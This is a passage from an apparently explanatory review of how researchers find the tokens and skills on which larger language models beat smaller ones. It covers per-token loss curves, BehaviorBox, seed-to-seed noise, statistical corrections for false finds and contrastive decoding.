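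Xia and colleagues found a similar result for wrong answers when they tested the models on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of language model tests, with two solved examples in each prompt. Larger models assigned higher probabilities to both the correct and the incorrect options, and accuracy improved when the two probabilities began to diverge.

Average accuracy on the 74 tasks followed validation perplexity closely, and the curves for the different sizes again overlapped. With equal training compute, smaller models did better than larger ones (apart from the 125-million model), because the larger ones were still early in training. Earlier researchers, who compared only finished models, had found what seemed to be sudden breakthroughs on six tasks. Average accuracy on these six rose steeply once validation perplexity fell below 8, which is also where the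 correct and incorrect options began to separate in the 30-billion and 175-billion models. Within a single training run, though, accuracy on each of the six rose fairly smoothly, with a lot of noise.

This agrees with *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. Perplexity is a weaker guide to any one task, and Xia and colleagues warn that their averages may hide important patterns in individual tasks. They also tested only models that shared the same data and training methods, and used only multiple-choice questions, which suit a model trained to assign probabilities to text.

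### Sudden and gradual gains on single tokens

Michaud and colleagues measured how the loss on individual tokens changes with model size, using Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting the weights that convert between tokens and vectors). The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several.

They borrow terms from genetics for the two patterns. A "monogenic" token depends on one skill, as cystic fibrosis depends on one gene, and a "polygenic" token depends on several. Subtraction works well for monogenic tokens, because if only the larger model has the skill, the whole gain appears in one difference. But suppose that predicting a token draws on five skills, each worth 0.5 nats, and the larger model has one more of them than the smaller. The difference is then only 0.5 nats. A search for gaps above 1 nat would miss it, and a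 lower threshold would also return many other tokens that improved slightly for various reasons. Even a large gap would be hard to interpret, because subtraction gives the total gain without identifying the skills behind it.

The Pythia models' losses did not cluster around two values, as they would if most tokens were simply learned or not learned. Losses in the sparse parity networks do cluster this way. Larger Pythia models did, however, predict a growing share of tokens almost perfectly. Michaud and colleagues add that some of the sudden drops in loss could be noise, since they had only one training run of each model size.

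A much larger experiment now favours the simpler pattern. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used more than 110 training runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. They described the loss on each token by a single S-shaped drop:

loss(a) ≈ final loss + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))]

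Here a is the position along the training run (or the amount of data, or the size of the model), and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The drop is centred on τ, which Wang and colleagues call the token's learning time. The height of the drop is Δ, and a larger λ makes it steeper. In their examples from three independent runs, each token's drop came at about the same time in every run. After they aligned the tokens by learning time, the drops had much the same shape.

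The formula gives a prediction for subtraction. If the smaller model is at position a₁ and the larger at a₂, the per-token difference is

Δ × [σ(λ(a₂ − τ)) − σ(λ(a₁ − τ))]

This is close to zero if both models are well before τ or both are well past it, and close to the full Δ if τ lies between them. In this account, comparing two models should pick out the tokens whose learning times fall between them. Wang and colleagues found that learning times roughly follow a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer later. By combining these times with the shared shape of the drops, they reproduced how quickly the average loss falls with training steps, data and model size.

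They also used the learning times to give more weight to training samples whose tokens the model was due to learn in a given period. Validation loss then fell 11% faster, which makes it less likely that the learning times are only a product of curve fitting.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A single S-curve can fit only one drop, and Wang and colleagues say they use it to extract the main drop from noisy data. A token could have one large drop and several smaller ones, which Michaud and colleagues would class as polygenic. Michaud and colleagues also had only a handful of model sizes, and chance variation between single runs can make one real drop look like several. Large differences between sibling models are therefore probably worth following up one by one, while small ones are a mixture of real drops and chance variation.

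### Grouping tokens by gradient

Even a perfect list of the tokens that the larger model predicts better would be too long to read. One way to sort it is with the gradient method that Michaud and colleagues used to estimate how common different skills are.

They chose tokens that the 19-million-parameter Pythia model predicted with a probability above 90%, and left out those it could copy from a repeated phrase earlier in the text, because these are very common and cluster badly. They scaled each token's gradient to length 1 and measured the angle between each pair of gradients. They then grouped the tokens with spectral clustering, a standard method.

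Within most groups, the model predicted the same token each time, usually for the same reason. Repeating the procedure on a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories produced one group containing the word "time" after "Once upon a", another containing commas after phrases such as "One day", and a third containing nouns that had appeared earlier in the story. The Pythia model's group of tokens that continue number sequences is more interesting for finding skills, because its members are different numbers, which a search by word would have separated.

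To compare two model sizes, one would run this method on the larger model, using tokens that it predicts confidently and the smaller model doesn't. Michaud and colleagues used only the smallest Pythia model because larger models have larger gradients. A gradient contains one number for every weight, so 10,000 gradients hold 190 billion numbers for the 19-million-parameter model and would hold 64 trillion for the 6.4-billion-parameter model. They describe the method as neither very principled nor scalable. It also assigns each token to a single group, although they say most tokens depend on several skills.

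### Two Qwen3 models on the same mathematics

Scoring a narrower kind of text makes the results easier to interpret. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 base models of several sizes on the same 20,480 mathematics problems. Each problem came with a long solution by the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, including its false starts and checks. The training helped the larger models far more. On AIME 2024, a competition for secondary school students, the 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 14.7% to 66.0%, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score went from 5.7% to 5.0%. On one number theory problem, the small model found the right candidates early and then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it reached its length limit.

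To see where the two models differed, Ren and colleagues scored 11 of the worked solutions with both. They chose these at random from solutions longer than 10,000 tokens, assuming that harder problems need longer solutions. The 11 solutions totaled about 122,000 tokens.

The 14-billion-parameter model gave a higher probability to 89.2% of the tokens, with an average gain of 0.252 nats across all tokens. The gap was greater than 1 nat, meaning one probability was more than about 2.7 times the other, on 9.3% of tokens in the larger model's favour and on 1.2% in the smaller model's favour. Among gaps above 3 nats, where the ratio is at least 20, those favouring the larger model outnumbered those favouring the smaller one by 18.7 to 1. As in the Pythia study, the larger model gained slightly on most tokens and substantially on a minority. Tokens with a gap above 1 nat in the larger model's favour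 contributed at least 0.093 nats of the 0.252-nat average gain.

Ren and colleagues then counted the words on which the larger model led by more than 1 nat. These are the ones they report:

| Kind of word | Words, with the number of large gaps |
|---|---|
| Turns in the reasoning | therefore (233), alternatively (91), maybe (79), wait (78), check (65), think (48), however (44) |
| Mathematical terms | digits (90), sqrt (89), sides (86), numbers (85), pentagon (34), polygons (33), expression (25), equation (24) |
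| Steps and results | compute (43), remaining (39), answer (36), correct (31), divisible (20) |

After subtracting overlaps, only seven words favoured the smaller model, each two or three times. Ren and colleagues conclude that it learned to do local calculations reasonably well but did not learn when to reconsider, try another approach or check a result. This fits how it got stuck on the number theory problem.

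The gap also varied between problems, averaging 0.443 nats on a detective-style logic puzzle and 0.436 on a problem about cutting up a shape, but only 0.158 on a simpler algebra problem. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that size matters most for long chains of reasoning. This is only weak evidence, because the comparison used 11 texts, with one or two of each kind.

The word list is suggestive, but the listed words account for only about 1,270 of the 11,305 tokens with a large gap, roughly a ninth. Raw counts also favour common words. "Therefore" appears often in solutions to mathematics problems, so its 233 large gaps might be a high or a low share of its appearances.

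A second problem is that words like "wait" and "alternatively" appear where the text could continue in several ways, which leaves more room for the two models' probabilities to differ. Halfway through a calculation, by contrast, the next digit is nearly fixed, and both models may give it a probability close to 1. The larger model may give "wait" a higher probability because it is better at detecting when a check is needed, or because it has learned more exactly how often the 32-billion-parameter model writes "wait" where another writer would put "hmm". The AIME scores show that the two models differ in skill, but not which gaps in probability come from that difference.

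Both models were fine-tuned on these solutions eight times, so some of the larger model's lead may come from memorization. Scoring solutions that neither model had trained on would have removed this doubt with little extra work.

### BehaviorBox, step by step

Ren and colleagues sorted their tokens by word, which suits a text about one subject. Tjuatja and Neubig designed BehaviorBox for mixed text, where the same word can appear in many unrelated contexts and nobody knows in advance what to look for. It works in five steps.

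1. It cuts the text into words, roughly at the spaces, and runs a separate model called Longformer over it. This gives every word an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that reflects the word's meaning and its context.
2. It adds two more numbers, the probabilities that the two compared models gave to the word. Two numbers would hardly count beside 768, so BehaviorBox scales them up until they make up 70% of the size of the whole list.
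3. It trains a sparse autoencoder on these lists of 770 numbers, with a dictionary of 3,000 features and an average of 50 active for each word. Here a feature stands for a group of words in similar contexts with similar probabilities, and not for a direction inside either of the compared models.
4. For each feature it collects up to 50 words that activate it most strongly. It keeps the feature only if the median difference between the models is above 0.1 in probability or above 1 in log-probability.
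5. It gives up to 20 of the words, with their contexts, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which decides whether they form a coherent group and writes a label. The same model then checks the label in a second pass, and Tjuatja and Neubig correct or discard the ones that are still wrong.

The weight of 70% in the second step is a compromise. In trials on a smaller text, a higher weight made each group more consistent in which model did better, but the group's members had less in common otherwise. At 90%, about 60% of the features never became active, compared with 4.5% at 70%.

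A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 passes only the first threshold in the fourth step, while a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 passes only the second, which matters for rare words. Tjuatja and Neubig had first tried testing whether the average difference was statistically significant, but that test accepted groups in which one model had a higher average without doing consistently better across the words.

One comparison covered the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models in two families, Llama 2 and OLMo 2. Out of 3,000 features, 13 remained in each family, eight favouring the larger model and five the smaller.

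| Family | Words in the group | Better model | Median difference in probability | Median difference in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Spaces in book formatting | 13B | 0.556 | 2.04 |
| Llama 2 | Casual dialogue and vernacular speech | 13B | 0.197 | 1.78 |
| Llama 2 | Abbreviated authors' names in bibliographies | 13B | 0.143 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 | A tab after another tab in stories | 7B | 0.999 | 9.27 |
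| OLMo 2 | Double commas in church registers | 13B | 0.627 | 2.08 |
| OLMo 2 | Stage directions for private thoughts | 13B | 0.421 | 0.82 |
| OLMo 2 | "wood" written for "would" | 13B | 0.032 | 1.55 |
| OLMo 2 | Notes about original illustrations in e-books | 7B | 0.944 | 3.65 |

The larger models did better on archaic and phonetic spelling, on vernacular speech ("carn't"), and on the conventions of bibliographies and archives. Tjuatja and Neubig call these "long-tail" styles, meaning that each is rare in the training text. The theories of skill frequency predict that the gains will be in such rare styles. The larger OLMo 2 model gave the spelling "wood" nearly five times the probability that the smaller one did, though the probability usually remained low.

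The largest gap in the whole comparison favours a smaller model. The smaller Llama 2 model predicted a tab after another tab almost perfectly, while the larger one gave it about a ten-thousandth of that probability. The two models probably learned different layout conventions, and it's unlikely that the larger model is too big to have this skill. The five groups that favour the smaller OLMo 2 model amount to two, because four of them contain the same stock phrase about illustrations. The fifth consists of filename extensions for compressed files.

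Some of the larger models' groups are also weaker than they appear in the list. When Tjuatja and Neubig removed words that didn't fit a group's label and recalculated the medians, 5 of the 13 Llama 2 groups no longer met either threshold. The median difference for the group labelled as descriptions of landscapes was 0.003 nats, effectively zero.

The number of groups is a poor measure of how far apart two models are overall. The two sizes differ by about 1 in perplexity, and comparing them gave 13 groups in each family. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of equal size differ by less than 0.1, but comparing them gave the most groups of any comparison. Tjuatja and Neubig think the gain from size may be spread over noisy, less coherent differences, while two families can differ in many clear ways that cancel out in the average. If so, new abilities in a larger model of the same family would be hard to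 find this way, because the gain from size is hard to sort into groups.

Most of this evidence concerns how well models predict existing text. To test whether the differences also appear in what models write, Tjuatja and Neubig had each of two models write 500 unprompted texts of 400 to 600 words. They chose eight strings from the groups they had found, such as tabs, commas and "https", and predicted which model would produce each one more often. Six of the eight predictions held at the usual significance level. Another string, "morrow" (as in "to-morrow"), didn't occur in the sample, but in 5,000 further texts one model wrote it 20 times and the other never did.

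This test compared Llama 2 and OLMo 2, each with 13 billion parameters. The result therefore confirms that BehaviorBox can find real differences between model families, but there was no such test between sizes. The test also used strings that are easy to count, and counting strings cannot show whether a model has become better at vernacular speech.

Different random starting points produced partly different groups, with more overlap among groups with large gaps. Tjuatja and Neubig suggest running the method several times and pooling the results, which would help find features that one run happens to miss, but not those the method cannot detect.

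### Why the finds are mostly style

None of the differences BehaviorBox lists between models of different sizes looks like a new ability in arithmetic, planning or programming. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters may be too small a change to produce many new abilities. The method also tends to find differences in style, for reasons that apply to most searches of this kind.

Clustering needs dozens of similar examples. Double commas in church registers look the same every time, so they easily form a group. When a model works out the number of days between two dates, the answer and the surrounding words differ in each document. Embeddings would place these examples far apart, even though the same skill produced them all. Gradients could in principle be used to group them, as they were for number sequences.

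Using plain probabilities as input, rather than their logarithms, has a similar effect. If a larger model raises the probability of a hard answer from 0.0001 to 0.01, the answer gains 4.6 nats, but the autoencoder's input changes by less than 0.01. A formatting mark whose probability rises from 0.3 to 0.9 gains only 1.1 nats but changes the input 60 times as much. The log-probability threshold cannot correct this because it only filters groups that the autoencoder has already formed.

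Ordinary text is also a poor test of skill. A writer could usually have continued in several ways, and a model scores better by guessing the one the writer chose. Style affects every sentence, but a page may have only one token that depends on a calculation. Tjuatja and Neubig's texts included many old books from Project Gutenberg, which helps explain the archaic spellings and the notes about illustrations.

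Still, a finding about style may point to something more general. To predict "wood" for "would", a model has to infer the writer's spelling habits from the earlier text and apply them to a new word. Following the layout of a parish register requires a similar adjustment. Xia and colleagues proposed much the same explanation for the larger models' advantage on random text. Several of the groups could therefore come from one broad improvement in adapting to the preceding text. BehaviorBox would list the effects of that improvement separately, and the reader would have to connect them.

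Much of the difference between the models is wording, even in reasoning text, where skill has more chances to show. *R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared two DeepSeek R1 models, with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, on 7.6 million tokens that the larger one had written in answer to questions. The smaller model's first choice differed from the larger model's token 10.8% of the time.

They then tested whether each difference mattered. They put the smaller model's token into the text, let the larger model continue to the end of the sentence, and asked a third model, Qwen2.5-72B, to compare the result with the original. They called a difference neutral if the meaning and logic were unchanged, as with "let us" for "let's", and divergent otherwise. Of all tokens, 4.9% were divergent, so more than half of the differences were neutral.

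| Kind of question | Tokens where the first choices differ | Tokens where the difference changes the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Programming | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| General questions | 20.2% | 9.7% |

A small share of tokens can have large effects. The two models gave different final answers to 45% of the AIME questions. On 17 of these questions that the larger model had solved, Fu and colleagues used the larger model only for the divergent tokens and the smaller model for the rest, and the combination still solved 16. They also trained a small network to predict which tokens the larger model should generate. With the larger model supplying 12.9% of the tokens, accuracy was 4.6 times that of the smaller model alone.

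Their results are also relevant to the words that Ren and colleagues found. The smaller model was much less certain at divergent tokens, where its average entropy (a measure of how widely it spreads its probability) was 3.8 times as high as elsewhere. Rare tokens were also more likely to be divergent. So the important differences are concentrated where the text could continue in several ways, but so is much of the harmless variation in wording, and the size of the gap alone doesn't distinguish the two.

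The same test would be a useful addition to subtraction. Researchers could take the tokens with the largest differences, swap in the smaller model's choice, and keep only those where the swap changes what follows. This is feasible, since Fu and colleagues labelled all 7.6 million tokens in about 2.3 days on eight GPUs. The test would remove most of the tabs and double commas, but it would miss cases where both models rank the same token first and the larger one only gives it a higher probability. It would also keep some differences that involve no skill, because a different but equally good approach to a problem counts as divergent.

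## Repeated training runs: how much of a difference is chance

Most comparisons of released models use a single training run of each size. Each run has a random seed that sets the starting weights and usually the order of the training text. Two runs that differ only in their seeds give slightly different models, so comparing them also produces a list of tokens that one model predicts better. Before crediting a gain to size, researchers need to know how much two models of the same size would differ.

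Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, described this problem and trained enough models to measure it. They used five sizes of BERT (MINI, SMALL, MEDIUM, BASE and LARGE), an older kind of language model that fills in missing words. Researchers usually fine-tune it to sort text into categories. For each size, they pretrained 10 models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times per task, again with different seeds, which gave 50 models per size for each task. The main task, MNLI, was deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The other two were judging whether a text is positive or negative and whether two questions mean the same thing.

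Changing the seed had little effect on overall accuracy, which had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, but it did change individual answers. Two BASE models with different fine-tuning seeds disagreed on about 8% of the items, though their overall accuracies differed by only 0.1 percentage points. Models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on 10.6%.

In a naive comparison of one LARGE model with one BASE model, LARGE does worse on 4.5% of the items and better on 7%. The two models therefore differ on 11.5% of the items, barely more than two BASE models differ from each other. Most of these differences could be due to chance.

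### Mixing the two sizes to measure chance

Zhong and colleagues therefore compared model sizes rather than single models. They defined an item's instance accuracy as the share of runs of a given size that answer it correctly. If 9 of 10 MINI runs and 3 of 10 LARGE runs answer an item correctly, its instance accuracy changes by −0.6 from MINI to LARGE.

Some items will still have a negative difference by luck. To count them, Zhong and colleagues put five small and five large runs in one group and the other five of each in a second group. The two groups have the same make-up, so any difference between them is chance. For any negative threshold t, they proved that on average

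share of items on which the larger size is truly worse ≥ (share with a difference of t or lower between the sizes) − (share with a difference of t or lower between the mixed groups)

The proof works item by item. If the larger size is at least as good on an item, the item falls below the threshold at least as often in the mixed comparison as in the real one, so on average it adds nothing to the right-hand side. An item on which the larger size is truly worse adds at most one. The subtraction can therefore overstate the number of such items only by chance in the particular runs.

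| Threshold t | LARGE against MINI | Mixed groups | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 4.22% | 0.35% | 3.87% |
| −0.9 | 0.91% | under 0.0001% | 0.91% |
| −1.0 | 0.48% | under 0.0001% | 0.48% |

LARGE is thus worse than MINI on at least about 4% of MNLI items, although its overall accuracy is 10 points higher. Picking the best threshold after seeing the results raises this bound by at most a tenth, according to Zhong and colleagues. They first got 6% by treating all 50 models of each size as independent. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are not independent, so the researchers merged each set of five into one, which left 10 per size and lowered the bound to about 4%.

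The usual alternative is to test each item separately and then apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the items it flags. This gave a bound of only 1.9% with 10 pretraining seeds. With two seeds it gave zero, while the mixed groups still gave 1.9%. With two runs of each size, the most extreme result is that both small models are right and both large ones wrong. If size made no difference and exactly two of the four runs were right, this split would occur one time in six. No single item can therefore be convincing, but finding more such items than chance would produce across thousands can be.

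### What the items look like

One of the researchers labelled 100 items per task by hand, without knowing which came from the set that MINI almost always got right and LARGE almost always got wrong. In MNLI, the official answer was clearly correct for 66% of that set and 86% of the other items. So LARGE was sometimes marked wrong for disagreeing with a doubtful official answer, but this explained only some of its errors. Zhong and colleagues read the rest and found no pattern, which shows that a list of examples may not reveal what a difference is, even when the difference is certainly real.

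They also found that items that improve from one model size to the next tend to improve again at the following size. The overall correlation between the gain from MINI to MEDIUM and the gain from MEDIUM to LARGE was zero, partly because an item that MEDIUM always gets right cannot improve. Among items with similar MEDIUM accuracy, the correlation was between 0.03 and 0.33. For three sizes closer together, it was between 0.07 and 0.40.

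In these small classifiers, fine-tuning caused two to eight times as much variation in answers as pretraining did. Comparing base models on ordinary text leaves only the variation from pretraining, which later researchers have measured token by token.

### How much single tokens vary

Average loss varies very little between repeated training runs, but benchmark accuracy varies more. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in loss of about 0.008 between runs of a 300-million-parameter model, whether the starting weights, the data order or both changed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model and finds that benchmark accuracy varied greatly even with the data order fixed, while perplexity was relatively stable.

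The largest public collection of repeated runs is a set of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs at each of five sizes. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy was generally consistent between runs of the same size. But on two sets of science questions, the runs agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers whose loss had spiked during training.

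Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five models of 124 million parameters for *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* and scored a million unseen tokens with each. The per-token losses of any two runs had a correlation above 0.95, which still leaves room for large gaps on single tokens. If losses have a standard deviation of 3 nats across tokens, a correlation of 0.95 means that the differences between two runs have a standard deviation of 0.95 nats. Ren and colleagues counted gaps above 1 nat as large.

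Chance differences between runs are also largest where new skills should appear. Chang and colleagues found that rare tokens varied most between runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports the same result for five Pythia runs at each size, comparing the models' whole probability distributions on 4,662 tokens. Rare tokens, nouns, verbs and adjectives diverged more than common tokens and function words. On rare tokens, the models disagreed more at the end of training than before it began. Runs of the larger models slowly became more alike again later in training, while runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. So in a comparison of two sizes, much of the noise probably comes from the smaller model.

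Even without retraining, a model can give slightly different probabilities each time it processes the same text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that these differences are about the same size in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Scoring the text twice with each model is enough to measure them.

### False finds among a million tokens

The number of false finds depends on the threshold, the number of runs and how unstable the tokens are. Suppose that the larger size has no real advantage on any of a million tokens. On 99% of them, the difference between one small run and one large run has a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, and on the other 1% it is 1 nat. Averaging n runs of each size divides both figures by √n. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the larger size will appear to lead by more than 1 nat (also BehaviorBox's log-probability threshold) on about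 this many tokens:

| Runs of each size | Among 990,000 stable tokens | Among 10,000 unstable tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 425 | 1,587 |
| 2 | 1 | 786 |
| 5 | 0 | 127 |
| 10 | 0 | 8 |

A second run removes nearly all the false finds among stable tokens, but unstable tokens need many more runs. A looser threshold would produce too many false finds for this kind of search. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) accepts a difference in average scores if it is at least about twice the standard deviation expected between two runs. That is sensible for a few averages, but among a million tokens, about 23,000 would pass in the larger model's favour by chance.

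Identifying which tokens improved takes more runs than counting how many did. Suppose that 1,000 of the million tokens show real gains, and that a researcher will accept a list with 5% false finds. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a token can then be listed only if chance would produce a result as strong as its own at most about 5 times in 100,000 (0.05 × 1,000 / 1,000,000). If the test uses only the ranking of the runs, the strongest possible result is every large run beating every small one. With eight runs of each size, chance produces this result for one token in 12,870, which is too often. With nine, it does so for one in 48,620, so the researcher needs at least nine runs of each size.

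Genetics researchers have long had the same problem because they measure thousands of genes in few samples. *Effects of filtering by Present call on analysis of microarray experiments* describes forming mixed groups with equal numbers of samples from each treatment group to count the genes that would seem to respond by chance. Tibshirani (2006), in *A simple method for assessing sample sizes in microarray experiments*, uses a small pilot study to estimate how many samples a full study needs. However, Jain, Cho and colleagues (2005) warn in *Rank-invariant resampling based estimation of false discovery rate* that estimates of the share of findings that are false may be unreliable with few replicates, so a pilot can mislead.

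Very large samples of text create the opposite problem, because they make even tiny effects statistically significant. When Chang and colleagues tested which properties of a token predict how it is learned, they had a million examples and every property was highly significant, so they reported effect sizes instead.

### Skills that only some runs learn

The normal distribution poorly describes how runs vary on tokens that depend on an all-or-nothing skill. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the repeated Pythia runs could predict the last token of a string that had already appeared once in the prompt. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but only some runs did at smaller sizes. The successful runs learned the task at different points in training, earlier on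 average in larger models, and the probability of the right token jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

The jump came with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the patterns of up to 16 attention heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, they recovered most of the gain. They mainly used one example per task, since the jump can come at different times for different examples of the same task.

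Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used many more seeds. They trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. Above a minimum size, the share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew, even where the most common result jumped from failure to success. A sudden new ability in a larger model can therefore come from a small increase in the chance that a training run learns it.

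To try this with larger models, Zhao and colleagues replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models with random weights, 80 times. They trained the models further on news text with 10% MMLU questions mixed in. The 0.5-billion-parameter models split into a cluster near 0% on MMLU, which had not learned the answer format, and a cluster at 25% (the score for guessing) or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored around 25% or higher. The smaller models' loss on MMLU also formed two clusters, but their loss on the training text had a single peak, so nobody could have told from the average training loss which runs had failed. This experiment tested relearning a format, and the odds of learning a skill from scratch could be quite different.

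Most tokens are more predictable than this. Chang and colleagues found that a token's loss followed a similar course in every run, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' examples. But a skill at the edge of what a model can learn is more likely to depend on the random seed, and comparing two model sizes is meant to find such skills.

Suppose that half the runs of each size learn a skill. If a researcher compares one run of each size, there is a 25% chance that only the larger model has the skill. Averaging over several runs helps surprisingly little. If the skill lowers the loss on a token by 4.6 nats, the larger size's average loss will be more than 1 nat lower 17% of the time with five runs of each size, and 13% of the time with ten. Raising the threshold to 3 nats would reduce these figures to about 1% and 0.1%, but it would also discard many real gains.

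Mixed groups handle such tokens better, because the method does not assume a normal distribution. The proof covers only yes-or-no outcomes, so a researcher could count a run as successful on a token if it gave that token a probability above 0.5. Suppose the share of successful runs is higher for the larger size by some large margin on 20,000 tokens, and the mixed groups differ by the same margin on 3,000. Then at least about 17,000 tokens show a real gain from size. The public Pythia runs would be enough to try this on models of up to 410 million parameters. The outlying runs would need separate treatment, because one bad run can change the results for thousands of tokens.

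### When there is only one large model

Nobody trains a frontier model ten times to measure noise. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because of the cost. They mention a set of ten 7-billion-parameter runs, but the checkpoints are not public. Repeated fine-tuning is cheaper, but a few runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 4.4 points, and the 95% interval for that standard deviation ran from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The paper estimates that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each variant.

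The objection is partly right for another reason. A developer who wants to know what one particular model can do should care about an ability even if another seed would not have produced it. Repeated runs help determine whether size caused the ability and whether the next model is likely to have it too. They also spare the developer from investigating thousands of gaps that reflect no ability.

One partial substitute is to repeat only the smaller model's training, which takes less compute and probably varies more between runs. If ten small runs all fail on a token, the failure is unlikely to be bad luck. But the single large run's success could still be luck. On a token where size makes no difference, the large run has a 1 in 11 chance of beating all ten small runs, so this would happen on about 91,000 of every million such tokens. A researcher would need to look for large margins or for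 many related tokens.

Comparing neighbouring checkpoints of the same run requires no extra training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models with ten different sets of starting weights and ten data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between the last checkpoints of one run also varied more between runs (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). The link is weaker for single tokens, where Chang and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.57 (R² of about 0.32). Neighbouring checkpoints also share whatever skills their run happened to learn, so comparing them can show which tokens are noisy but not whether the run learned a skill by chance.

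Another option is to look for differences in one half of the text and test them on the other. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, split prompts this way to compare an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a version trained on reasoning. One language model proposed differences based on some of the answers, and another tried to use each proposal to tell the two models' remaining answers apart. On one set of prompts, only about 25 of 50 proposals passed. They still had to correct for multiple tests, using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, because holding out half the data does not remove that problem, as *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) explains. If a researcher tests 25 false proposals at the 5% level, one or two will pass on average.

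Held-out text protects against coincidences in the text, but not against chance differences between training seeds. If a model happened to learn a skill in one run, it will show that skill on the held-out half too. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports a fine-tuning example in which a larger training set seemed to help. With one seed, part of the improvement was statistically significant across the test items, but the effect disappeared after retraining with three new seeds. For a group of tokens, the Multi-Bootstrap method from *The MultiBERTs* (2021) accounts for both the variation between seeds and the limited test data, but it needs several runs.

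The tokens on which the larger model does worse provide another check that takes no extra work. If chance gaps favour each model equally often, the number of these tokens gives a rough upper limit on the number of false gains. In the Qwen3 comparison, large gaps favoured the larger model almost eight times as often as the smaller one, so chance of this kind could explain at most about an eighth of the gains. BehaviorBox does worse on this check, since up to five of the eight groups that favoured the larger model in each family could be due to chance in the particular training runs.

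Developers who train three or more sizes can also check whether a gain continues. If the middle model did well on a token only because of its seed, the next larger model will tend to lose the gain. Zhong and colleagues found that real gains tend to be followed by further gains. The correlations they measured were modest, so the check works better for a group of tokens than for a single one.

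## Text generated or ranked by the difference

Researchers can also use the differences between two models to generate new text or to choose between answers. If the differences were due only to chance, this should make the results worse. Generated text can reveal differences that don't appear in any document a researcher would have thought to score.

### Contrastive decoding

A language model only computes probabilities, so producing text also requires a rule for picking tokens. Always picking the most probable token (greedy decoding) tends to give repetitive text, while picking at random in proportion to the probabilities lets the text drift off topic. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) instead picks tokens by the per-token difference. Small models produce repetitive or off-topic text more often than large ones do, so subtracting the small model should cancel these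 faults and leave what the larger model does better. The method considers only tokens to which the larger model gives at least a tenth of the probability of its top choice.

A prompt about Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii shows why the method needs this plausibility rule. Li and colleagues report both models' probabilities for the irrelevant token "NetMessage" and the larger model's probability for "1961". I made up the other three probabilities.

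| Next token | Larger model | Smaller model | Score (nats) | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.4 | Yes |
| 1961 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.3 | Yes |
| NetMessage | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10.5 | No |

Without the rule, "NetMessage" would easily score highest, although the larger model gives it a probability of only 3 in a billion. The rule requires a probability of at least 0.04, so "1961" is chosen instead. The rule also helps when both models are confident in the right token. After "unic", both give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is only 0.0006 nats and many wrong tokens could score higher. The rule excludes those tokens because they share only the remaining 0.01 of probability.

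Ranking the tokens of an existing text by their differences has the same weakness, because a misprint that neither model expects can have a gap of 10 nats. A plausibility rule would remove such misprints, but it would also discard some real gains, such as a hard answer whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 while a wrong answer stays at 0.5.

Li and colleagues used GPT-2 and OPT models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and subtracted the predictions of the smallest model in each family. Human readers judged the resulting text more coherent 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that samples from the most probable tokens. Besides the difference in size, Li and colleagues credit their search for the highest-scoring text, which avoids unlucky random choices, and the shorter context they gave the small model.

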